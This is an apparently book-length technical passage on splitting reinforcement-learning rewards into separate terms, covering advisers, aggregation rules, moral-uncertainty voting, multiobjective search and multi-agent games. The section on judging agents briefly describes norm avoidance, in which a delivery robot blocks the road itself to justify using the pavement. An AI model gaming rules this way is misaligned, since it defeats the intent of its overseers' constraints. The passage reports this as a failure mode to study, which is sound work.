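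A task reward and a harm penalty easily produce an attractor. Suppose the delivery robot has w = 1 and can also wait at the door before deciding. The pay adviser's estimate for waiting is 9, which assumes the robot takes the fast route next, while the harm adviser's estimate is 0, which assumes it stays at home. Waiting therefore scores 9 in total and the fast route scores 6, so the robot waits at the door forever, although maximising the weighted sum directly would have sent it out. This happens at any discount factor above 0.6. At w = 2, harm cancels more of the pay, so any discount factor above 0.2 is enough.

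### What rules attractors out

Agents can also get stuck between goals that don't conflict in principle. In an example from Laroche and colleagues, an agent has a wall to the south and a fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. A step towards one fruit takes the agent further from the other two. With γ = 0.9, such a step scores 0.9 for the nearer fruit and 0.729 for each of the others, for a total of 2.358. Bumping into the wall uses up a turn but leaves every distance unchanged, so each fruit scores 0.81. This totals 2.43, more than any step towards a fruit, so the agent keeps walking into the wall.

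On an otherwise open grid, eating the three fruits one after another has a true value of about 1.88, and bumping into the wall forever has a true value of zero. The egocentric sum overestimates both, but it overestimates the value of bumping into the wall by more.

Laroche and colleagues prove two conditions under which attractors can't occur. One is that, for every adviser, no action is worse than losing a turn. This can hold in scheduling, where each adviser is responsible for one job and the worst an action can do is fail to advance it. It fails in navigation, because a step in the wrong direction is worse than standing still.

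The other condition is a low discount factor, γ. Attractors are impossible when γ is at most 1 / (number of actions − 1), provided that the agent can undo every move, nothing happens by chance and no reward is negative. With four actions, this limit is 1/3, at which a reward ten steps away counts for less than a fifty-thousandth of its value. An agent that discounts so steeply would give almost no weight to delayed harm.

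A harm penalty breaks both conditions because it is a negative reward and it makes the fast route worse than losing a turn for the harm adviser. Neither theorem therefore rules out traps when designers use egocentric advisers for ethical terms.

### Agnostic and empathic planning

An adviser can also assume that the agent will act at random from the next step on, which Laroche and colleagues call agnostic planning. All advisers then evaluate the same random policy, so their values add up correctly and attractors disappear. But the agent becomes too cautious near danger. If two of the four moves on a narrow bridge lead over the edge, an agent moving at random has an 87.5% chance of falling within three steps. An agnostic agent may therefore avoid the bridge, even though it could walk straight across.

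In empathic planning, each adviser assumes the agent will take the action the aggregator would choose. The table compares the three methods for the robot at the door, where the fast route scores 6.

| Assumed next move | Pay adviser's value for waiting | Harm adviser's value for waiting | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adviser's favourite (egocentric) | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Random (agnostic) | 4.06 | −1.74 | 2.32 |
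| The aggregator's choice (empathic) | 9 | −3.6 | 5.4 |

Under empathic planning, both advisers expect the robot to take the fast route after waiting. Waiting would only delay the same trip by one step, so the robot leaves at once.

The proof that empathic planning finds the best policy takes three steps. Each adviser's value for an action is its own reward plus γ times its value for the aggregator's next choice. Adding these up with the weights gives

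Q(s, a) = average of [total reward + γ·Q(next state, aggregator's choice)]

By definition, the aggregator chooses the action with the highest total Q in the next state. The equation is therefore the Bellman optimality equation, the standard equation for optimal values, which has only one solution.

Each adviser has to see the full state to know what the aggregator will choose, but advisers are quick to train mainly because they see only part of it. A pay adviser that sees only the street map can't tell when the robot will stop for a pedestrian, so it has to guess. If the harm adviser guesses differently, the sum of their values no longer follows the equation. Laroche and colleagues have no proof that the values settle when advisers see only part of the state, let alone that they settle on the best policy, although the values always settled in their experiments.

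### Results in games

Laroche and colleagues compared the methods in their maze game, Pac-Boy, which has 76 positions. Eating a fruit gives a reward of 1, touching a ghost gives -10, and a game lasts up to 300 steps. Each possible fruit position has an adviser that distinguishes 76 states, and each of the two ghosts has an adviser that distinguishes 5,776.

| Planning | γ | Behaviour after training |
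|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | 0.4 | Close to optimal |
| Egocentric | 0.9 | Went to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came near |
| Agnostic | 0.9 | Rarely ate all the fruit |
| Empathic | 0.9 | Close to optimal, but struggled to finish the last fruits |

The egocentric agent with γ = 0.9 barely beat a simple single learner with the same input features. With γ = 0.4, the egocentric agent finished games about 20 turns sooner than the empathic agent, because heading for the nearest fruit happens to be a good strategy in this game. With noisy rewards, however, the γ = 0.4 agent could no longer detect distant fruit, and the empathic agent outperformed it even when the empathic agent's rewards had 100 times the noise variance.

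These results confirm that attractors occur in practice and that the planning method matters. Another experiment suggests why advisers can still be useful. The researchers calculated the correct values for a 5-by-5 fruit-collecting grid and trained a small neural network to reproduce them from 1,000 examples. Acting on the true optimal values would in theory collect fruit much faster than acting on the egocentric ones, but the network learned the egocentric values so much more easily that it performed better with them. It learned faster still when it predicted a separate value for each fruit.

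The egocentric values were easier to learn even when the network predicted only their sum, so part of the benefit comes from replacing the correct target with a simpler, less accurate one rather than from separating the terms. The network also received all the answers in advance, so the test does not show whether advisers help an agent that has stopped exploring.

The best-known success for advisers is the Hybrid Reward Architecture. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) tested it on a fruit-collecting task and on Ms. Pac-Man. In the fruit task, the split agent and a standard deep Q-network had identical networks and differed only in whether training compared the separate values or their sum with a target. The split agent learned clearly better, and it did best with agnostic planning. Both agents trained on moves from a random policy,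 so the comparison again leaves out the problem of an agent that stops trying.

In Ms. Pac-Man, every pellet, fruit and ghost had its own adviser. The agent learned close to 1,800 separate value functions, each over about a thousand states, where the whole game has around 10⁷⁷. These are the final scores:

| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |
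| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier program | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| Standard method (A3C) given object positions | 2,423 | 589 |

Giving A3C the object positions hardly changed its score, so the input alone doesn't explain the gap. But the split agent also had separate values for each map, a hand-written penalty for touching ghosts and special exploration mechanisms. A later version scored the maximum of 999,990 by memorising successful sequences of moves, which is evidence that the game is predictable rather than that advisers help.

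Splitting the reward into hundreds of parts did not stop the agent from getting stuck. Without exploration mechanisms, it performed very poorly because it repeated the same bad route over and over. Van Seijen and colleagues fixed this by adding a component that gave every action a random bonus during the first 50 steps.

### Why the weights come back

The aggregator needs the advisers' values on a common scale. In Ms. Pac-Man, each adviser learned a value between 0 and 1 for reaching its object, and the aggregator multiplied it by 10 for a pellet and −1,000 for a ghost. The researchers chose −1,000 because it gave a fair balance between scoring points and staying alive. Designers usually tune reward weights in the same way.

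The agent's scores rose to about 10,000 points, then fell. When only a few pellets remained, the ghost penalty outweighed the pellets' value and the agent couldn't finish a level. The last pellet can add at most 10 to an action's value, while a ghost value of 0.02 subtracts 20. The fixed weight failed because the number of active advisers changed during the game. The researchers rescaled the combined value of the point-scoring advisers to between 0 and 1 and changed the ghost multiplier to −10.

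Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, show that no aggregator can avoid such problems entirely. They apply Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, to advisers with different goals. A reasonable aggregator should

- work with any set of advisers
- take an action that every adviser prefers
- choose between two actions without being swayed by a third
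- ignore changes in the scale of an adviser's values
- not let the same adviser win every time.

With three or more actions, no rule meets all of these requirements. Adding up the values fails on scale.

In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Simpkins and Isbell simulated a rabbit with one adviser for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. When they multiplied the wolf adviser's rewards by 10, an agent that added up the advisers' values settled at a lower score. Their own method, Arbi-Q, learns which adviser to follow in each state and ignores the size of the advisers' values, so the change did not affect it.

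However, Arbi-Q needs a reward of its own. The rabbit's aggregator received 1 for eating, 0.5 for each step in which it avoided the wolf without eating, and 0 for meeting the wolf. These numbers are a new set of weights. Simpkins and Isbell also used them as the score for comparing the methods, which gave Arbi-Q an advantage. Arbi-Q also can't compromise, because it always follows one adviser's favourite action. For the delivery robot, it could choose the fast route or home, but never the middle route.

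An aggregator can also use the lowest value instead of the sum. Bouton, Julian and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning*, consider a car that has a separate value estimate for each pedestrian. Suppose one manoeuvre has a value of −1 for each of five pedestrians, and another has a value of −4 for one pedestrian and 0 for the rest. The sum favours the second manoeuvre (−4 against −5), but the minimum favours the first (−1 against −4) because it depends only on the pedestrian at greatest risk.

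Bouton and colleagues point out that neither rule guarantees the best policy, since each estimate assumes that the car has only one pedestrian to avoid. They therefore train a neural network on the full problem to predict a correction to the combined value. The correction significantly improved the results, and the corrected policy did better than one trained on the full problem without any split. This seems a sensible use of advisers, because their inconsistent estimates are a starting point that further learning can correct.

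*Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) estimates a separate value for each reward term when training robots, but it still weights the terms and selects rules that change those weights over time.

### Voting among moral theories

An owner may be unsure which moral theory the agent should follow, and theories don't measure value in a common unit. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, give each theory an adviser and a credence (the designer's degree of belief in the theory). They want a theory's influence to depend on its credence and not on the size of the values it assigns.

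They tested this on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent intervenes. In one version, the agent can divert the trolley towards two other people or push a large man in front of it. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed. The deontological theory judges actions by rules, so it counts only harm the agent causes, and it treats pushing the man as especially bad.

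| Action | Utilitarian value | Deontological value |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

In Nash voting, each theory has a fixed number of votes to cast for or against actions in each episode. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, in which no theory would gain by changing its votes on its own.

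The theories learned to vote tactically, each putting its whole budget on its preferred action. The theory with the higher credence therefore won, and the agent almost never diverted the trolley. In the classic version, where diverting the trolley harms one person, the number of people on the main track did not affect the agent's choice. The agent took the stakes into account only when a second dilemma with unknown stakes followed, because saving votes could then be useful. Training was also often unstable.

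Variance voting prevents tactical voting by calculating the votes directly from the theories' Q-values. It divides each theory's Q-values by their typical spread across actions, then multiplies them by the credence in that theory. The agent diverted the trolley when the two credences were similar, and the stakes affected its decisions. To keep the values consistent, Ecoffet and Lehman compute each theory's Q-values for the policy that the agent actually follows, as in Sarsa.

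They note that, for fixed spreads, this is equivalent to running Sarsa on a single weighted sum in which each theory's weight is its credence divided by its spread. Variance voting therefore has the same limits as a weighted sum. It can select the compromise in the trolley problem because that option is on the convex hull when X is at least 3. If pay and harm voted this way on the delivery robot's routes, the robot would not take the middle route under any credences.

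The spread also depends on options that neither theory would choose. Suppose the agent only ever faces one dilemma, with five people on the main track and one on the side track. It diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. Now add a doomsday button with a value of −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. Both theories rank it last, but the button increases the spread of the utilitarian values so much that the credence needed to divert the trolley rises to about 89%. In Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments, adding this button changed many decisions from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, but it did not affect Nash voting.

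All of these experiments used tiny grid worlds. Ecoffet and Lehman don't recommend one method over the other and expect the choice to depend on which flaw matters least in a given application. A designer who can find a defensible common scale should probably use it instead of either voting method, since both are meant for cases where no such scale is available.

### Judging agents

A judging agent evaluates what the learner has done instead of estimating the reward it will receive. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes AJAR, a framework with such judges that Alcaraz developed with co-authors. A judge decides whether an action was ethical with respect to a particular moral value. AJAR turns the judgement into a number and combines it with the task reward, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learns from the result.

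*Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) simulates an energy grid in which households, offices and schools learn how much energy to use and trade. They are rewarded for their own comfort, equal comfort for everyone and avoiding over-consumption. If each of these had its own judge, a school that heated its rooms during a shortage might pass on comfort and fail on over-consumption.

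Judges don't predict the future, so they can't create attractors by disagreeing about it. But the learner still receives a single combined reward, so judging doesn't address the do-nothing trap, and converting the judgments into a number sets the weights. The main benefit is transparency. Alcaraz's own system decides whether a rule applies in a given situation using explicit arguments that people can inspect.

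He also identifies a weakness he calls norm avoidance, in which the agent exploits the rules instead of behaving as intended. For example, a delivery robot that must stay off the pavement unless the road is blocked could learn to block the road itself and then take the pavement. A judge that checked only whether the road was blocked would approve.

### Separate values as a diagnostic tool

Advisers can also show a designer why an agent behaves as it does. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues learn a separate value for each reward term under the agent's current policy. They train the policy on the weighted sum of these values, so the goal stays the same and egocentric attractors don't arise.

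They measure a term's influence by how much the agent's decision would change without it. At w = 1, the delivery robot takes the fast route with or without the harm term, so the term has no influence even though it lowers the reward by 4. At w = 4, the robot would go out if the harm term were removed, so the term has a large influence. Even a term with a high value has no influence if that value is the same for every action.

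In one simulation, a two-legged robot received a reward for moving forward and a penalty for falling. The forward term dominated its decisions except at two points, when it was about to fall into a pit and when it had stopped in front of an obstacle. At the obstacle, the penalty for falling dominated, which suggests that the robot stood still because moving risked a fall. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that it may have needed more exploration there. The total reward alone would not have shown a designer why the robot had stopped.

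Learning several values is harder than learning one. A simple version of the method did significantly worse than the standard algorithm across eight simulated tasks. The researchers then changed how the method combined its estimates and added CAGrad, the gradient method from the previous section. The revised version did slightly better than the standard algorithm on average, but its scores varied more. The researchers don't claim that splitting the values improves performance in general.

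Separate values also help a designer raise a penalty gradually. MacGlashan and colleagues use them to find terms that discourage exploration, then bring those terms into the policy step by step. A harm adviser can start learning on the robot's first trip, while its weight in the policy is still zero, so when the designer raises the weight, the robot already has an estimate of which actions do harm.

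## Does treating the terms as separate objectives leave fewer local optima?

Advisers keep the reward terms separate while an agent estimates values. A designer can also keep them separate while searching over whole policies, an approach called multiobjectivization by decomposition. The goal is still the highest total, but the search compares candidates term by term. For one simple kind of search, this provably never adds local optima and can remove some.

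### Why the split cannot add traps

The proof concerns a hillclimber, a search that holds one solution at a time and looks at its neighbours, the solutions one small change away. An ordinary hillclimber moves to a neighbour if the neighbour's total is at least as high as the current solution's. After the split, the hillclimber compares the terms separately and moves to any neighbour that the current solution does not dominate. One solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every term and better on at least one.

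According to *Multiobjectivization by decomposition of scalar cost functions*, published in 2008, splitting a sum can do only one thing, which is to create plateaus of incomparable solutions. To see why, suppose that solution x dominates its neighbour y. Then f1(x) ≥ f1(y) and f2(x) ≥ f2(y), and at least one of these is a strict inequality. Adding them gives

f1(x) + f2(x) > f1(y) + f2(y)

A dominated neighbour therefore always has a lower total, so the split hillclimber can still move to any neighbour with an equal or higher total, as the ordinary one can. It can also move to a neighbour with a lower total if at least one term improves.

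These extra moves cannot increase the number of traps. If the split hillclimber cannot leave a group of solutions, neither can the ordinary hillclimber, which has fewer moves, so the group must contain at least one point where the ordinary hillclimber gets stuck. Separate traps don't overlap, so each contains a different such point.

For example, suppose a search starts at A, whose only neighbour is B, and B also borders C.

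| Solution | Total | One way to split it | Another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | (4, 1) | (3, 2) |
| B | 4 | (1, 3) | (2, 2) |
| C | 8 | (3, 5) | (3, 5) |

The ordinary hillclimber stays at A, because moving to B would lower the total from 5 to 4. If A is (4, 1) and B is (1, 3), the split hillclimber can move to B, which is worse on one term but better on the other. From B it can move to C, which is better on both terms, and it stays there because C dominates B. If A is (3, 2) and B is (2, 2), the split hillclimber also stays at A, because A dominates B, even though the totals are still 5 and 4.

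Splitting the terms therefore cannot increase the number of local optima, but it may not reduce it. A split helps only if a step that lowers the total raises at least one of the terms. If each term were half the total, the terms would always rise and fall together, and the split hillclimber would behave exactly like the ordinary one.

### What the extra freedom costs

Moves that lower the total can also lead away from good solutions. If C were split as (7, 1), neither B nor C would dominate the other. The hillclimber could reach C, go back to B and A, and keep moving among the three. It would have to store the best total it had found, and on a large plateau it might take a long time to find anything better.

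The solutions can also get steadily worse. A hillclimber that accepts any solution the current one doesn't dominate may move from (4, 1) to (1, 2) and then to (2, 1). But (4, 1) dominates (2, 1), which is worse on the first term and equal on the second.

Practical methods usually prevent this by keeping an archive of the best trade-offs found so far and rejecting any solution that a member of the archive dominates. The archive can bring back some of the local optima, though. If the only route to C ran through (2, 1), the archive would block it. The proof no longer applies because it compares a neighbour only with the current solution. An archive never rejects a solution with a new highest total, but it can reject the intermediate solutions needed to reach one.

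Splitting a weighted reward has a further drawback, because multiplying the harm term by any positive number doesn't change which solutions dominate which. The delivery robot's three options are incomparable at w = 1, w = 4 and w = 400, so a split search moves among them in the same way however heavily the owner weights harm. The weight matters only when the owner picks a winner from the solutions the search has visited.

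More terms also make the comparison less useful. Suppose a small change is equally likely to improve or worsen each term, independently of the others. With two terms, the current solution dominates a quarter of its neighbours. With ten, it dominates about one in 1,000, so the search accepts nearly every move and is close to a random walk.

The effect on running time can be very large in either direction. The 2008 paper analysed simple hillclimbers on four example functions, and in each case the split or the archive changed the running time from exponential to polynomial or the reverse. For a problem of size 50, a polynomial such as n³ gives 125,000 steps, while the exponential 2ⁿ gives about 10¹⁵.

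### Is the benefit specific to the split?

Knowles, Watson and Corne introduced multiobjectivization in 2001. *Empirical Study on the Benefits of Multiobjectivization for Solving Single-Objective Problems* reports that their hillclimber with split objectives outperformed a comparable ordinary one on two problems: an abstract puzzle and the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. For the travelling salesman problem, they cut each tour into two parts and treated the length of each part as an objective. The hillclimber could then accept a change that shortened one part even if it lengthened the whole tour.

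An ordinary hillclimber is a weak baseline, though, because it can't leave a local optimum. Almost any method that sometimes accepts a worse solution could beat it. Handl, Lovell and Knowles, in *Investigations into the Effect of Multiobjectivization in Protein Structure Prediction*, examined this problem on a real weighted sum, the energy of a protein. The sum has six terms, and the task is to find the shape with the lowest total. They grouped the terms into two objectives, one for the forces between bonded atoms and one for the remaining forces.

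They ran three hillclimbers for 10,000 steps each: an ordinary one that used the total, a split one that treated the terms as separate objectives and kept an archive, and a hybrid. The hybrid used the total until it had gone 20 steps without moving, then used the split until it found a new best total. On a small molecule with two adjustable angles, the ordinary hillclimber got stuck most often when steps were small, and all three reliably found the best shape when steps were large. On a molecule with 17 angles, the split hillclimber did worse than the ordinary one with small steps and better with large ones. The hybrid matched the better of the two in both cases, which suggests that splitting is most useful as a temporary way to escape local optima.

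Handl and colleagues also tried splits with no physical meaning. One used the sum of all the angles as one objective and the energy minus that sum as the other. This arbitrary split did best on the small molecule, because the search could drift steadily along the smooth objective until it left the local optimum. On the larger molecule, the physical split did significantly better than the arbitrary one when the steps were large, so what the terms represent sometimes matters too.

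Their last experiment gave the hillclimbers another way to escape local optima, a random jump that mixed the current solution with a random one. With the best settings for each method, the ordinary hillclimber with jumps and the split one without them showed no statistically significant difference. The experiment used only 15 runs per setting on this molecule, so it could have missed a small difference. The experiments also didn't test restarting the ordinary hillclimber from new random points, which is often the escape method that needs the least computation.

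Shi, Sun and Zhang (2019), in *Multi-objectivization Inspired Metaheuristics for the Sum-of-the-Parts Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, provide better evidence for the split itself. In the travelling salesman problem, they randomly split the length of every road into two parts, so each tour had two lengths that added up to the original one. When the search reached a local optimum, it looked for improvements around only the neighbours that the optimum did not dominate, rather than around every neighbour.

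They also tested versions without guidance from the two parts, to check whether the extra searching alone explained the gain. With a suitable correlation between the parts, the guided methods did significantly better than the unguided ones on most test problems. The correlation needs tuning because parts that always agree allow no new moves, while parts that nearly always disagree allow almost any move. These results suggest that splitting an objective can help guide a search as well as allow more moves. They don't suggest that ethical terms are especially good for this, since the parts were random.

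Garza-Fabre, Toscano-Pulido and Rodriguez-Tello, in *Multi-objectivization, Fitness Landscape Transformation and Search Performance*, likewise describe decomposition as a way of accepting moves to inferior solutions. That seems right, so a designer considering a split should compare it with other methods that accept such moves.

### Adding a helper objective

Much of the research on multiobjectivization keeps the original objective whole and adds another one, called a helper. The proof above only partly covers this case. A neighbour with a higher original score is still never dominated, but one with an equal score is dominated if it does worse on the helper. A helper can therefore guide the search across a region where the original score is flat, but it may guide it away from solutions with higher original scores.

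Brockhoff, Klein and colleagues (2007), in *Do Additional Objectives Make a Problem Harder?*, prove that adding an objective can make the same problem faster or slower to solve, depending on the objective. In their example, a search has to find a string of n ones. On the way, it reaches a path of strings that all have the same score, where it moves at random. The search takes about n³ steps on average. Adding a second objective that counts ones makes it faster by rewarding steps towards the goal, while adding one that counts zeros makes it exponentially slower, because each step along the path towards the goal leaves the original score unchanged and lowers the second.

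Helper objectives can also connect separate groups of local optima. In *Multi-objectivization Relaxes Multi-funnel Structures in Single-objective NK-landscapes*, Tanaka, Takadama and Sato (2026) study funnels, which are clusters of local optima that mostly lead to one another. A search that escapes one local optimum may land in another in the same funnel. Their problems have 18 yes-or-no choices, which give 262,144 possible solutions, and a setting K that controls how many choices interact.

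The method adds a random helper that is easy to solve, starts at the helper's best solution, and moves through solutions that no neighbour dominates. At every setting except K = 2, the easiest, it found the best solution more often than iterated local search, which repeatedly disturbs a local optimum and climbs again. Iterated local search is a fairer comparison than a plain hillclimber, and it had the same limit of 32,400 evaluations as the new method. However, that limit is an eighth of all possible solutions, and no search could cover that share of a neural network's possible policies. On the hardest problems, the new method succeeded only about 30% of the time.

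*Multiobjectivization of Local Search* (Steinhoff, Kerschke and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to gradient descent, with a bowl-shaped function as the helper. The search first goes downhill on both functions until their gradients point in nearly opposite directions. It then descends to the nearest local optimum of the original function. From there it moves towards the bottom of the bowl until it enters a new valley, where it repeats the process. It stores every point it visits, so the best one is available at the end.

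In their demonstration, a standard local search stopped in the valley nearest its starting point, while the new method continued through several valleys. They present this as a test of the principle, not a performance study. Passing through several valleys takes more evaluations than descending into one, so a fair comparison would let the standard search restart until it had used the same number. The new method also moves only towards the bottom of the bowl, so it can miss a better valley elsewhere.

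### From solutions to policies

All these results concern a search over complete solutions. They apply to reinforcement learning if each solution is a complete policy and the search compares policies by the return on each term. The returns must add up to the total for every policy, as they do with a weighted sum and a shared discount factor. The search must also accept incomparable policies. Finally, it must measure returns accurately, because noise can hide that one policy dominates another.

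Under these conditions, the split can make it possible to escape the do-nothing trap described earlier, in which a success adds 10 to the reward and harm subtracts 20. The table shows expected returns for four policies.

| Attempts | Success rate | Task return | Harm return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 10% | 80% | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 80% | 8 | −4 | 4 |

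An ordinary hillclimber rejects the move from no attempts to 10% because the total falls, but one that treats the terms as separate objectives accepts it because the task return rises. Once the agent makes some attempts, every gain in skill improves both terms, so the search keeps it. When the total rises above zero, the search can switch back to the sum, as the hybrid does on the protein problem, and increase the number of attempts.

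The advisers in the previous section could not do this, because they added their values before choosing an action. But the split search would also start making attempts if the penalty for harm were 20,000, since the weight doesn't affect which moves it accepts. That may be fine in a simulator. On a street, forcing the agent to attempt 5% of its jobs would have a similar effect, and the owner would know in advance how many attempts to expect.

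Most reinforcement-learning algorithms don't accept policies in this way. They follow the gradient of a total, so keeping the terms separate changes nothing if the algorithm adds them before each update. MGDA, described earlier, accepts only steps that improve every term, so it can have more stopping points than the sum has. For example, it would not move from (1, 3) to (6, 2), although the total would double from 4 to 8. Whether splitting the terms leaves fewer or more local optima therefore depends on which moves the algorithm accepts.

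### Several shaped copies of one reward

Researchers in reinforcement learning have used the term multiobjectivization in a different sense. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques* (2020) describes a method by Brys and colleagues that makes several copies of one reward and uses a shaping function to add a different hint to each. For the delivery robot, one copy might include a hint about distance to the customer and another about traffic. The survey criticises the theory for not clearly explaining how to split a problem, and notes that the user still has to set weights for the copies.

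In this method, each copy contains the whole reward rather than part of a sum. If the shaping is potential-based, all copies rank the policies in the same order, as explained earlier. No two policies then become incomparable, so no plateaus appear, and any benefit must come from faster or more reliable learning.

This benefit is plausible because different hints help in different places. *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2014) and the related *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (2015) combine shaping with ensembles, which are groups of learners that pool their estimates. "Off-policy" means a learner can learn about one policy from actions chosen by another, so all members can use the same experience. Such an ensemble needs more computation than a single learner but no extra trips by the robot.

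Ensembles can help even when all members have the same reward, because averaging reduces random errors. To test whether the different hints matter, a researcher would compare the ensemble with one of equal size whose members all receive the same shaping. The researcher could also compare it with a single learner that receives all the hints at once. If the single learner did as well, there would be little reason to divide the hints among several learners.

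### Copies trained with different weights

Training several complete agents, each with its own weights, gives a designer several chances to avoid a bad result, but so does restarting one agent several times. In the household-robot experiment described earlier, 16 of the 20 runs with the full penalty from the start ended with success rates below 10%. If one run in five avoids this result, ten independent runs with the same reward have an 89% chance of producing at least one that does. Ten agents with different weights would need a higher chance than that to show that varying the weights helps.

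Treating the terms as separate objectives may well leave fewer local optima, because some weights make the trap less likely. In the do-nothing example, an agent with a penalty of 5 would keep practising, and the designer could then continue its training at the true penalty of 20. By training several agents with different penalties, the designer doesn't need to know beforehand which starting penalty will work, as they would if they gradually raised one agent's penalty. The final comparison must use the owner's weights. Each agent still maximises a weighted sum, so none can be trained to prefer an outcome inside the convex hull.

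Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, use changed rewards to find better outcomes in games between several agents. The following example shows how this can work. Two robots can each carry light parcels for 3 points, or carry a heavy one together for 4 points each. A robot that tries to lift the heavy parcel alone loses 10. Trying is worthwhile only if the other robot will help with a probability p for which

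4p − 10(1 − p) > 3

This requires p to be above 93%, so two robots that start by choosing at random will learn to carry light parcels. Suppose that, during training, the heavy parcel instead gives a reward of 8 and trying alone carries no penalty. The condition becomes 8p > 3, so any probability above 37.5% is enough, and the robots learn to cooperate. When the designer restores the original reward, both keep cooperating, because stopping would reduce a robot's reward from 4 to 3.

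Tang and colleagues train policies on randomised rewards, then continue training the best of them to achieve higher payoffs. They report that in their games, including grid worlds and the online game Agar.io, standard methods always settled on the same equilibrium, with a poor payoff for every player, even with advanced exploration techniques. If that holds for every random start, more restarts would have reproduced the same result, and the changed rewards explain the improvement. The most direct check would be to give the standard method as many training runs as the randomised one and compare the best results.

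The robots with the heavy parcel received a single number as their reward throughout, so the gain in this approach comes from temporarily changing the reward rather than from keeping its terms separate.

### Merging separately trained copies

*Rewarded soups* blends the parameters of copies that were each trained on a single reward, so the proof about incomparable solutions does not apply. A copy trained on one term can still avoid a local optimum that the full sum would create. In the do-nothing example, a copy that receives only the task reward has no incentive to stop attempting the task and could reach a success rate of 95%.

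A copy that receives only the harm penalty would learn to do nothing rather than to work carefully. Suppose its success rate stays at 50%, and merging averages the two copies' attempt rates and success rates. The merged agent then attempts half the jobs and succeeds at 72.5% of those, for a total return of about 0.9 per job offered. Under the same full reward, the task copy alone would earn 8.5, and no blend of the two would earn more. In this example, training on the task reward avoids the trap, but merging undoes most of the gain.

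Averaging can also produce a policy worse than either copy. In the earlier example with two states and one parameter θ, the policies at θ = 0 and θ = 1 have expected costs of 10 and 2, but the policy halfway between them has an expected cost of 12.75. Averaging works only if performance stays good along the line between the copies' parameters. This is more likely when the copies start from the same capable network and training changes them only a little, as in fine-tuning language models.

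To test fairly whether merging avoids local optima, a designer would do several runs with the full weighted sum, using the same total amount of training as the merged copies, and compare the best of those runs with the best blend. The adjustable trade-off mentioned earlier is a stronger reason for merging. Trying eleven different weights on harm would normally take eleven training runs, but a designer can train two copies and then test eleven blends of them without further training.

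## What happens when separate agents in one world carry different weights?

Agents in the same world affect each other's returns, unlike copies trained separately, and no single agent controls the whole outcome. If learning converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium. There may be several equilibria, and if the agents have different rewards, the outcome the owner wants may not be one of them.

### The climbing game

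Dividing control among agents can trap them in a poor outcome even when they all have the same reward. Claus and Boutilier (1998) show this with the climbing game in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. Two agents each choose one of three actions without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the reward shown in the table.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
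|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

At first both agents choose at random. Agent 1's average reward is −6.3 for A, −7.7 for B and 3.7 for C, and agent 2's is −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7, so both start to prefer C and earn 5. Agent 2 then discovers that playing B while agent 1 plays C earns 6. Once agent 2 plays B, agent 1 discovers that switching to B as well earns 7. They stop improving there, because if either agent tries A alone, the reward falls to −30. Both would have to switch to A at the same moment to get 11.

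*Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this problem relative overgeneralisation. An agent judges each action by its average result against whatever the other agent plays, so an action that is excellent when paired with the right action from the other agent, but terrible otherwise, looks bad. If agent 2 plays only A or B, agent 1 should try A only when it is more than 77% sure that agent 2 will too.

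Giving agents more information about each other doesn't solve the problem. Claus and Boutilier compared agents that ignore each other with agents that learn the value of every pair of actions and count the other agent's past actions. The two kinds performed similarly. The better-informed agents can learn that A with A is worth 11, but they still weight that value by how likely the other agent is to play A.

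In another of Claus and Boutilier's games, the agents get 10 if both play A or both play C, 2 if both play B, a penalty if one plays A and the other C, and 0 otherwise. Against a random partner, any penalty above 8 makes B look better than A or C. With a penalty of 100, the agents almost always end up with the reward of 2. A heavy penalty for failed attempts discourages cooperation here, just as it discouraged the single agent from attempting its task.

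A single controller that chose both actions in the climbing game would have nine options, and trying each would reveal the payoff of 11. With exact gradients, the guarantee for policy-gradient methods would also apply, because the controller could have a separate parameter for every pair of actions. Two agents that choose independently can produce only some of the possible joint policies, and the guarantee can fail when policies are restricted. But the number of joint actions grows quickly as agents are added, which is a good reason to divide control. Ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions.

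If each −30 in the table stands for a reward of 0 and 30 units of harm, and each agent has its own weight w on harm, the equilibrium worth 7 survives every pair of weights, equal or unequal. When both agents play B, one that switches to A alone gets −30w instead of 7. Even with w = 0 it would get only 0, so it has no reason to switch.

A new reward term can move both agents to 11, which the weights can't do. If the designer gives agent 1 a bonus of more than 37 for playing A, it will switch, and agent 2's best reply is then A as well. Both agents will stay at 11 even if the designer then removes the bonus. The temporarily changed rewards in the parcel example work the same way. The drawback is that the team earns −30 until agent 2 responds.

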